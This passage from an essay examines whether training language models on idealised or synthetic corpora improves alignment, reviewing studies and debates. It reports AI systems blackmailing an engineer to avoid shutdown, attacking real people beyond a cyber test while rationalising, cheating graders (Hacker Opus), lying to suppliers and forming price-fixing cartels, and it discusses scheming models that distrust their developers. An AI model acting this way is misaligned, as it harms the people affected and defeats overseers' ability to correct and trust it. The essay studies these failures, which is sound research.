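A comparison between two versions of Claude bears more directly on what a model loses when its developers remove its experience of cheats. Anthropic had trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents. The deeplearning.ai article *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* reports that Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it had contributed to misbehaviour.

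In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model behaved better than its predecessors but was much easier to cheat. Earlier Claude models had lied about paying refunds and tried to control their competitors. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and the testers found no other deceptive or power-seeking behaviour. But it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

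*Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on LessWrong, says the missing training made the model more vulnerable to scams and hostile instructions. Andon Labs explains the poor results differently. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7, so it had to compress its memory more than twice as often and may have forgotten more. It did much better at a lower setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7. It also often left its machine mostly empty and overpriced its drinks, problems unrelated to trust. Forgetting probably accounts for part of the decline, and the missing training could account for some of the rest.

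If the training did matter, this is a warning for anyone planning an idealised corpus, because Opus 4.8 had presumably read about many scams in pretraining and Anthropic removed only one component of its later training.

The comparison also suggests that a model can learn to cheat by practising against cheats. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that a later model, Claude Fable 5, lied to a supplier about having a lower quote from a competitor. In other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. But a model can be both honest and cautious. Sonnet 4.5 resisted manipulation best in Microsoft's market, and in Andon Labs' test it put honesty ahead of short-term gains from collusion in its reasoning.

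### Predicting what people do

Post-training may give a model an idealised picture of people even if its corpus was realistic. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with post-trained models from the same developers to see which better predicted 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games.

In one of these games, a seller learns whether a product is good and sends the buyer a message about it. The seller profits from every sale, even when the product is bad, so the buyer has to judge over 20 rounds whether to believe the messages. The researchers also used a prisoner's dilemma that 195 people had played for ten rounds. They showed each model the game up to the point where a person had to decide, and measured the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject".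 They calculated how closely these matched what the person did. The table shows how often each kind of model predicted better, excluding pairs that gave unreliable or uninformative predictions.

| Setting | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game | 81 | 13 |
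| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

The base models predicted people's choices better than the post-trained models in 213 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games. The post-trained models did better on one-shot games and lotteries, so post-training hadn't made them worse at prediction in general. They also did better in the first round of bargaining, by 61 comparisons to 32, but the base models did better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. The post-trained models could predict how people treat a stranger, but not how people respond to someone they have a history with. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, instead of what they themselves would choose, made no difference.

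Shapira and colleagues think that post-training favours the behaviour people approve of, such as fairness, over what they often do, such as bluff and retaliate. In theory, a common kind of reinforcement learning changes the probability of a response x to

P(x) ∝ P_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β),

where r(x) is the reward for the response and β controls how far the model can move from the base model. Suppose that a base model gives retaliation a probability of 40% and cooperation 60%. If retaliation earns 2β less reward, its odds fall by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its probability falls to about 8%. An idealised corpus would reduce P_base as well, so the model would start with a low estimate of retaliation and post-training could lower it further.

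The study tests only prediction, and a model that predicts people badly might still refuse to pay a suspicious supplier. It also covers only open models and simple choices. But its results suggest that post-training on approved behaviour would not correct an overly kind view of people, and might make it worse.

### A model that trusts nobody

Developers could make a model very hard to cheat by training it to suspect everyone, but it would then fail its honest users. In the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius hallucinated a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee there pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius responded irritably and threatened to find another restocking service. Gemini made a similar mistake when it accused Andrej Karpathy of trying to trick it about the date.

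The prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the downside of starting with suspicion. Suppose a suspicious player defects in the first round and then plays tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move. Against an ordinary tit-for-tat player, the two take turns defecting and each scores 25, instead of the 30 each would have scored if both had started by cooperating. Against a constant defector, the suspicious player scores 10, while an ordinary tit-for-tat player would score 9. If all the honest players use tit-for-tat, starting with suspicion is worthwhile only when more than five-sixths of opponents are defectors.

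How suspicious a model should be also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that a request is dishonest, L the loss from being cheated and H the loss from turning away an honest person. Refusing is better when

p > H/(H + L).

If a forged invoice would cost $9,000 and delaying a genuine supplier would cost $50, the model should hold the payment whenever p is above about 0.55%. If someone asks to replace a $2 bag of crisps and refusing an honest customer would lose $5 of goodwill, the model should refuse only if p is above 71%. The invoice threshold lies between the base rates used earlier, 0.01% in the corpus and 2% in deployment, so with no other evidence a model that relied on its corpus would pay at once, while one that knew the deployment rate would check first.

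Making a model less suspicious usually means it misses more attacks. The commentary on Opus 4.8 reports that the model raised fewer false alarms about prompt injection than Opus 4.7, but its failure rate against these attacks was 0.26%, up from 0.07%. Only a model that is better at telling honest from dishonest requests can reduce both kinds of error.

An idealised corpus could make a model more likely both to trust dishonest people and to distrust honest ones. The honest people in the corpus may all be polite and consistent, with their documents in order, whereas real honest people sometimes lose receipts, contradict themselves and get angry when a machine questions them. A model that had learned about fraud only in later training might mistake these people for frauds, while trusting a forger whose letter resembles the documents it read in pretraining.

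## Do values learned from an idealised corpus carry over to real tasks?

A model could understand the world accurately, recognise abuse and detect a forged letter, and still act badly because it has the wrong aim. Developers who add stories about admirable AIs to the training corpus hope that the model will adopt the characters' values. But the stories only show how these characters behave in fiction, while a deployed model is more likely to be reconciling invoices or repairing a database, where no narrator points out the moral choices.

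### A coin at the end of the level

A simple video game gives a clear case of an AI learning the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun. The game's character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level.

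The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had always worked in training.

This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, because the agent was still good at the game but had the wrong goal. An agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin, but only because it was bad at the game. To tell these failures apart, the researchers compare two explanations of the agent's behaviour, written τ:

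P_agent(τ) = the sum, over all possible goals R, of P(R) × P(τ | R)

P_device(τ) = the sum, over all possible mechanisms d, of P(d) × P(τ | d)

A mechanism here is a fixed way of responding that isn't directed at any goal. The agent has misgeneralised if its reward is low and P_agent is, on average, greater than P_device. This means that it does badly at the intended task, but its behaviour is better explained as the pursuit of some other goal than as the output of a mechanism.

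An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score can hide the problem. In a later replication, also called *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got a randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava could easily explain the difference, so it may not have learned to pursue the coin at all.

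More varied training helps a lot. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent became much more likely to go for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Other tasks needed more variety. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. Letting the cheese appear in a wider region around the corner helped, but the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large.

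In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. The researchers then offered the agent a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem, and they reported that it chose the gem 89% of the time. It's hard to call this a mistake, since colour and shape had always appeared together in training and nothing had indicated which one mattered.

### Kindness and gentle stories

An idealised corpus can contain the same ambiguity. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn the goal "be kind" and trains it on thousands of gentle stories about kind AIs. The stories fit another goal equally well, which is "act as characters in gentle stories act". Bayes' theorem gives the odds between the two goals after training:

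P(kind | stories) / P(genre | stories) = [P(stories | kind) / P(stories | genre)] × [P(kind) / P(genre)]

If both goals predict every story equally well, the ratio in the first bracket is 1, so training leaves the odds unchanged, however many stories of this kind are added. The outcome then depends on which goal the model was already more inclined to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect this to be the unintended goal in many cases, because it may rely on simpler features. For example, a model can pick up the conventions of a genre from tone and wording, without working out what will happen to people, as kindness requires.

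Even in ordinary use, being kind to a user can require a different response from the one a character in a gentle story would give. For example, a user might ask for an opinion on his first novel, which is bad, and mention that he is about to leave his job to write full time. The character would encourage him, and he would find his readers by the last chapter. Because a real novelist may not find readers, a kind adviser would tell him the novel is bad before he resigned.

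An ideal learner would need very few stories like that to settle the question. Suppose a character tells the truth with 90% probability if its goal is kindness and 30% if its goal is to follow the genre. Each story in which it does multiplies the odds in favour of kindness by 3, so ten of them multiply the odds by 59,049. Real networks learn less efficiently, as the mazes show. A developer who removes every painful scene from the corpus may remove the scenes needed to tell the two goals apart.

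The model could also learn real kindness but apply it only to text that reads like fiction. That behaviour would fit every story in the corpus too.

The comparison with CoinRun is loose in one respect, because the CoinRun agent received a reward for reaching the coin, while a base model only predicts what characters will do. A language model's "goal" here is whatever aim best explains how it acts as an assistant. Langosco and colleagues also point out that failures of ability and failures of goal are hard to separate in models that learn from examples instead of rewards. A model that gives the novelist bad advice may put too little weight on helping, or it may have misjudged the novel.

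### The effect on multiple-choice questions

Tice and colleagues tested whether documents about well-behaved AIs changed the choices a model made. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions, each offering the model being tested an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned action always has some attraction, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the answers, and averaged the results.

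Of the questions, 2,671 are based on articles, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 are based on textbook material. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AIs | 51% | 40% |
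| Web text plus documents about aligned AIs | 9% | 6% |

The article questions were very close to the training text because the researchers had generated the documents from those same questions, an average of about 2,800 aligned documents for each. The model had therefore read thousands of accounts of an AI making nearly the same choice as the one in the test.

They wrote no documents for the textbook questions, but the aligned documents improved the answers to those almost as much. So the model had learned more than a list of answers. Still, both sets of questions had the same author, format and themes. A forum post, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, illustrates the difference between easy and hard tests of generalisation with a network that learns to recognise forks. A new fork of a familiar design, seen from a familiar angle, is outside the training data but easy to recognise.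 A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much harder. The textbook questions resemble the first fork.

The documents about misaligned AIs had a much weaker effect, which disappeared on the textbook questions. One possible reason is that ordinary web text already describes so many misaligned AIs that a few more made little difference.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When the models were instructed in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The benefit therefore persisted after post-training, at least on the article questions.

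Surprisingly, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs also ended up better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training, as seems to happen with toxic language.

The aligned model got slightly worse during post-training. The researchers think this is because the safety examples were about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, which did little to prepare the model for questions about AIs deceiving people and seeking power.

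Developers may not need to add the documents from the start. Tice and colleagues added 500 million tokens of them during the last 1% of base-model training, about a tenth of the amount in the main experiment. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices only two percentage points more often than the model trained on them throughout.

The average score on seven general tests fell slightly, from 49% to 45% when the aligned documents were present throughout training and to 47% when they were added late. The documents also did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on something narrowly harmful, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in general.

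Most importantly, choosing an answer about what an AI would do is different from carrying out a task. Tice and colleagues could measure only the models' answers, because the models were too small to work through long tasks with real tools.

### The same documents in a larger model

OpenAI used the same documents to test a more capable model on more realistic tasks. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes experiments on a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' aligned documents, about 340 million tokens, with no other text mixed in. They trained a second copy on the same number of misaligned documents and gave a third copy neither set.

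The researchers then post-trained every copy into a reasoning model, first on example answers and then with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other problems. They left out all safety training so that it couldn't mask the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy trained on aligned documents did best and the copy trained on misaligned documents did worst, as expected. But the differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller on the textbook questions than on the article questions. All three copies also chose the aligned answer much more often than Tice and colleagues' models had.

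This order did not hold in ordinary conversation. The researchers ran seven tests, including one for compliance with the Model Spec, OpenAI's account of how its models should behave. Another used anonymised ChatGPT conversations, chosen because they tended to provoke deceptive replies. Training on aligned documents and training on misaligned ones produced similar results on five of the seven tests. Training on aligned documents gave better results in a scenario that tempted the model to blackmail someone, while training on misaligned documents gave better results on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being across twelve fields, including health, education and law.

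Training on either kind of document gave results at least as good as training on neither. This is odd if the model was copying the characters it had read about, because half of them behaved badly. OpenAI suggests that any documents about AI alignment may make the subject more salient to the model, however the characters behave. Reinforcement learning might then teach good behaviour from fewer examples.

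The researchers also tested the models as agents. Some tests gave the model a chance to break rules secretly or underperform on purpose, and others set coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. The copy trained on the aligned documents scored best on tests of whether it would falsify logs or collude with another agent, and worst on a test of checking a long document. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

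Goal misgeneralisation could explain this pattern. A model that had learned to be trustworthy should have done better on all the tests. One that had learned to recognise a question about AI safety and choose the approved answer would do well on Tice and colleagues' questions and gain little elsewhere, which is roughly what happened. But the experiment can't confirm that explanation. Reinforcement learning improved scores on most of the chat tests for every copy, so it may have outweighed whatever values the model learned from the documents.

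OpenAI calls the results preliminary and says that different documents, more documents, or documents added earlier in training might work better. Even so, the experiment seriously weakens the case for treating a low score on Tice and colleagues' questions as evidence that a deployed agent will behave well.

### Teaching reasons as well as actions

Anthropic got a better result by different means. Kutasov and colleagues were trying to correct a failure the company had found in 2025, when models in fictional workplace scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations without tools. The researchers concluded that Claude had not learned how to behave as an agent and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as AIs usually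 do in such stories.

In one experiment, which used a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Some of its good conduct was evidently tied to the character called Claude and did not carry over when the model played other roles.

The researchers first tried to fix the problem by training Sonnet 4 on transcripts of scenarios that closely copied the test. In each scenario, an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, but didn't use it. They then tried better transcripts, and finally something much less like the test. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios, about blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

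| Training data | Approximate size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | None | 22% |
| Near-copies in which the AI declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Near-copies in which the AI also reasons about its values | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The first result is surprisingly poor, given that every transcript showed the right action in a situation very similar to the test. Adding the reasons for the action made the training far more effective.

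In the advice conversations, a person asks the model what to do when they could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model takes no action itself and uses no tools. Yet training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution. A model trained on data that skipped this step misbehaved 19% of the time, only a little less than a model with no added training.

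Training on near-copies can also make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic used them for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have learned to refuse a certain kind of temptation, much as the CoinRun agent learned to reach a certain place.

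Kutasov and colleagues also tried something closer to an idealised corpus. They trained a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, with an emphasis on fictional stories about good AIs, and then on a small set of general conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The researchers say the stories were not written to target blackmail or the other test scenarios.

Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations. They narrated the AI's thoughts as well as its actions, and showed it setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism and staying calm. When the researchers added about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to an earlier set of documents, rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the emphasis on psychological health was necessary, or whether any stories about kind and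 ethical AIs would have worked.

The benefit also persisted through reinforcement learning. The researchers trained several versions of a model in Anthropic's small Haiku class on tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour. Some versions had already been trained on the constitutional documents, and these continued to perform better than the others.

Even so, the model did not fully adopt the character it had read about. It answered differently when the researchers asked what it believed than when they asked what Claude believed. Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap. One would expect such a difference if a model had learned facts about a good character without entirely taking them as facts about itself.

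*Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues, uses documents for a similar purpose. When an assistant refuses a request in a training conversation, many rules could explain the refusal, such as never discussing medicines or never giving a dose without knowing the patient's age. The model could learn which rule was intended from documents that discuss the intended rules and the reasons for them.

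### Why the results differ

Differences between the training data and the tests explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI confirmed the effect on Tice and colleagues' questions but did not find it on tests that Tice's team had not run. But such differences can't be the full explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues' stories were also very different from the blackmail test and still worked.

The amount of text explains even less of the difference in results. OpenAI used 340 million tokens of documents and found no consistent benefit in realistic tests, while Anthropic found a significant benefit with 14 million tokens of stories. The comparison is rough because the models were different, but it suggests that OpenAI would not have solved the problem just by adding more of the same text.

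The documents' content probably matters more. Tice and colleagues' documents describe many different AIs, each facing a dramatic choice. Kutasov and colleagues' documents describe Claude in detail and explain its values, and later training gives the model the role of Claude. A model trained only on Tice and colleagues' documents may learn that AIs choose well in safety scenarios, but have no particular reason to apply this to itself while fixing a program. Giving reasons is not enough by itself, since Tice and colleagues' documents also explain why the AI rejected the wrong action.

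Training after the model has learned from the documents may matter just as much. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems and included no safety training. Anthropic tested persistence with tasks that rewarded harmlessness, so this training exercised the values described in the documents. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning of this kind. Values learned from text may persist when later training uses them and fade otherwise. If so, the same idealised corpus could work at one company but not at another because their later training differs.

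The late timing of OpenAI's documents is a weaker explanation. OpenAI added them after pretraining, but Tice and colleagues found that late documents worked nearly as well as early ones. Their comparison didn't include a long period of reinforcement learning, so early documents might still have an advantage in that case.

The tests also differed in how much room they left for improvement. OpenAI's models already did well on the multiple-choice questions without any documents, while Anthropic's test started with a blackmail rate of 65%. OpenAI also says that documents about alignment might make a model better at noticing when someone is testing it. Such a model could score higher without behaving better in real use.

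Another OpenAI experiment shows that when a model practises good conduct in some settings, its behaviour can also improve in quite different ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer* describes a model trained by reinforcement learning on realistic conversations in fields such as healthcare, law and engineering, with rewards for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being. This training made up only a small share of post-training, but the model improved on 44 of 53 independent tests. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on deception and reward hacking.

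This supports the idea that values carry over better when a model learns them in realistic situations. It's less encouraging for training on an idealised corpus, because the improvement came from graded practice in difficult conversations rather than from text about a better world. No one has directly compared this method with Anthropic's.

### Good conduct in one setting only

Bad conduct can also stay within the setting where a model learned it. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic, who trained a version of Claude on the worst tasks they could find, many broken or impossible to do honestly. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated inventively on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the ordinary model on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape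 onto the internet.

When the researchers told Hacker Opus that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment, however, it did some of the things it had otherwise refused to do. The model had kept its ordinary values and learned a separate way of behaving for graded work.

With emergent misalignment, by contrast, a narrow lesson affects the model's behaviour in general. Researchers can't yet predict which lessons, including lessons in kindness, will spread beyond the context in which the model learned them.

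Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general remark, not a measurement, but it carries some weight because Anthropic also published the most encouraging results, those of Kutasov and colleagues, seven months earlier. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues describe the methods that worked best and also found that plain demonstrations of good behaviour often fail.

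An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, shows how far a model's conduct can depart from its stated values. In July 2026, the institute was testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking skills in a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

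The institute then replayed the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* that the model often went ahead with an attack even in cases where it said, when they asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

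In each replay, the model received a summary of what it had done so far and could either continue or answer a question about whether continuing would be harmful. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the researchers repeatedly edited this summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall.

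A false belief could explain some of this. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, much as Gemini treated news from 2026 as a hoax. A model that thinks no real people are involved may see no conflict with its values. In the replays, this conclusion was correct, but the model's reasons for it were not valid.

But honest mistakes would sometimes go the other way, whereas The Indian Express reports that the model never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real. Its errors always favoured carrying on with the task. The institute calls this motivated reasoning. A model like this can already say that the attack would do harm, but that knowledge has too little influence on what it does during a task, so it doesn't need more information about the world or a better account of right and wrong.

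The replays covered only cybersecurity, so other kinds of work might not produce the same behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic has applied its new methods to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 was probably trained on many documents about an AI that would never have carried out these attacks. The replays can't show whether that training made the attacks rarer, because there was no version of Mythos 5 without it for comparison.

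## What if the model finds out that it was misled?

A model trained on stories about admirable AIs may later learn that its developers commissioned those stories to influence it. Tice and colleagues published their method and Anthropic has described its own, so later models can read about both in their training text or through a web search. A model that learned why the stories were written might start to distrust the other things its developers had taught it.

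How much distrust is reasonable depends on what the model discovers. If it learns only that a story was fiction, that is usually harmless, because people go on admiring characters they know to be invented. If it learns that a claim about the world was false, such as a news report about a company that never existed, it should drop the claim and anything it inferred from it, but the developers could have made an honest mistake. If it learns that the developers planted the claim deliberately, it has reason to doubt whatever else they told it, even on unrelated subjects.

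This kind of doubt can grow quickly. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that its developers deceive it as a matter of policy. Honest developers get 1 claim in 100 wrong, and deceptive ones falsify 1 in 5. If the model checks a claim and finds it false, the odds of deception rise by a factor of 20, and the probability goes from 1% to 17%. A second false claim raises it to 80%. If the developers had said beforehand which texts were invented, the model would learn nothing new about their honesty from finding a falsehood in one of them.

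### The argument that idealised training could backfire

*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gives the fullest version of this worry. Its author accepts that adding synthetic documents about good AIs may work for moderately capable models, but sees a danger in models with high situational awareness, meaning models that know a lot about what they are and how people are training, testing or using them. The author, who calls the argument speculative, thinks such a model might become paranoid and deeply mistrust its creators, in ways that are hard to notice.

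The argument starts with the claim that language models should be able to recognise the documents as fabrications. A language model wrote the documents, and no other text in the corpus refers to them, whereas many texts mention a real event or a famous novel. Language models are also good at working out who wrote a text and why.

If a model recognises that its training data contains a large amount of artificial text, and gaps where its developers removed something, its understanding of itself has to account for both.

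A language model that finds out it was misled could identify with a character already in its corpus. In a familiar kind of story, parents decide that the world is full of dangerous knowledge and raise their children on a false picture of it. The children find out, come to resent their parents, break free and fight to liberate others. *The Matrix* has a similar plot. The role suits a language model well because its corpus also contains real discussions among researchers about how to control AIs they don't trust. The author expects a model that identified with this character to be prone to scheming and deception.

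None of this requires the model to have feelings. Turner worried that a model might take on the character of the bad AIs it had read about. The essay applies the same reasoning to his remedy, suggesting that a model that finds out it was misled might take on the character of the deceived children it had read about.

This objection predates the method. Shortly after ChatGPT appeared in 2022, someone in an online discussion asked whether it would be better to train such a model on text with every story about AI rewritten as a happy utopia. A commenter replied that "safe" training data risks causing trouble once the AI learns that the real world is nothing like it.

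### Can a model tell which documents are fabricated?

The essay's author cites an experiment on whether models learn to rely on some sources more than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on facts about famous people, whose names they had replaced with random aliases. The training text included definitions, such as one linking "xyz" to Cleopatra, and questions, such as what xyz did (answer: "Queen"). Every definition began with one of two tags that had no meaning of their own. The "reliable" tag appeared only on definitions that agreed with the answers to the questions, and the "unreliable" tag only on definitions that didn't.

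The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, with the same tags but no questions. These definitions were all correct, so any difference in what the model learned had to come from the tags. Afterwards, the model answered more questions correctly about people whose definitions had the reliable tag. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it was stronger in larger models.

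This is evidence that a model can learn how much to take from a document, but the data were artificial and one result is still unexplained. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag.

The experiment also gives the backfire argument less support than it first appears to. A source counted as "reliable" if it helped the model to predict other text. Invented documents that agree with one another would also count as reliable, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread, consistent-seeming material such as conspiracy theories could mislead a model in this way. A wholly idealised corpus would contain nothing to contradict its inventions, so training on it would not teach the model that they were unreliable.

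A model may also learn less from a document without remembering that it was fake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe on the model's activations to identify which tag an alias's definition had carried. In the standard version of the experiment, the probe did no better than chance. The tag had affected what the model learned but had apparently left no usable record in the model. The probe succeeded when the researchers put the alias before the tag, so whether a tag leaves such a record may depend on details as small as word order.

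One critic of the essay cited newer evidence against it, a finding by Slocum and colleagues that a source's apparent credibility made little difference to what models came to believe.

Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently been finetuned on false information and asked them to identify it. One model had learned an invented account in which Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, did well in trials and won unanimous approval. It replied that emerging medical research was a common area for mistakes, and gave Relyvrio as an example.

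The models named the planted topic about as often when the researchers said the information was true as when they said it was false, so naming it doesn't show that a model detected a lie. The training had made the topic more prominent without marking it as false. Once the researchers added ordinary web pages and a marker to the training data, the models could rarely identify the topic in a single reply. They did much better when a second model helped them investigate over four turns. A deployed model may therefore not discover a planted belief by itself, but could with a persistent user's help.

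The essay's author had two answers to the critic. The first is that a more capable model, with a more coherent picture of the world, might come to keep idealised documents distinct from its genuine knowledge, as happened with the most blatant falsehoods that Slocum and colleagues planted. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that greater capability helps. The planted beliefs took hold especially well in GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tried, although it is now well behind the best models.

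The author's other answer is that alignment pretraining uses far more synthetic text. By the author's count, it uses 11 billion tokens, compared with 20 million in Slocum and colleagues' experiments and perhaps 2 million in Krasheninnikov and colleagues'. With about 550 and 5,500 times as much text, a model might detect a pattern that it would miss in the smaller sets. But the synthetic documents made up half of Slocum and colleagues' training mixture and only about 1% of Tice and colleagues' corpus, so by that measure they should have been easier to detect in the smaller experiment. Some methods also use far less synthetic text than alignment pretraining does. Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail with 14 million tokens of stories, fewer than Slocum and colleagues used to plant a single fact.

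### When would the discovery happen?

Another critic doubted that a model could notice the deception during pretraining or midtraining, because that would require high situational awareness. This critic doesn't expect such awareness at those stages by default, even in models much more capable than today's. The documents serve their purpose if they give the model a good starting point for reinforcement learning before it becomes that aware.

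*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) gives this reply some support. It found that post-training makes a model better at distinguishing text it is producing, as the assistant, from text it is only reading. For example, when the researchers began the assistant's answer on a different topic from the one it had planned, the model became less certain about what should come next. A base model, which never saw the consequences of its own output during pretraining, lacks much of this ability, so it has little reason to treat a document about an AI as a document about itself.

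The essay's author accepted the point and changed the account. In the new version, the base model stores real and synthetic documents differently but draws no conclusions. The assistant character emerges in post-training and uses the stored difference to reason about how its developers trained it. The study is also compatible with this version, since it found that the assistant has a special status only after post-training. But nobody has shown that an assistant can sort its pretraining documents into real and fabricated ones, and the failed probe suggests that it may be unable to.

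A model could also find out that it was misled without remembering the documents, by reading a published description of its own training. It could then conclude that many of the good AIs it had learned about were invented, even if it couldn't name one of them. This seems the most likely way for it to find out.

The second critic saw no reason why a model that found out would object to these documents in particular. Developers use synthetic text for many purposes, perhaps including teaching models about machine-learning papers. Every corpus also depends on what data was available, how good it was and what the developers could afford, so there is no natural corpus that the model should have been trained on instead.

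The author answered that synthetic text for improving abilities doesn't interfere with a model's beliefs about the world, whereas alignment pretraining does. For example, a made-up algebra problem doesn't mislead anyone about algebra. This is a good answer for documents that claim to report facts, but a weak one for openly fictional documents, which would hardly give a model grounds for complaint. Tice and colleagues used both kinds, including invented news articles, research papers and textbook chapters as well as science fiction and film summaries.

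### Why would it rebel?

The last step of the argument is the weakest. The first critic pointed out that there is no empirical evidence that models resent this kind of training, and thought the opposite more likely. A model with no particular leaning might resent the later training that changed it, while a model that was well disposed from the start would have less reason to resent the training that made it that way.

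The author conceded that the evidence is weak but argued that the possible harm justifies more research. Tice and colleagues found that good tendencies learned in pretraining persist through post-training. A paranoid character learned in pretraining might also persist, and might be harder to remove than a fault introduced later.

An ordinary corpus contains stories about deceived children who rebel, and plenty about children who learn the truth about Father Christmas and remain fond of their parents. Which kind of story a model followed would presumably depend on what its developers had hidden, why they hid it, and whether they admitted it.

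A wholly idealised corpus would not contain *The Matrix*, or any parent who deceives a child, so a model trained on it would have no rebel to imitate. But the model would also have no examples of people forgiving a lie. The first serious deception it encountered would be by its own developers, and its training would not have shown it how to respond.

### Telling a model that it is an angel

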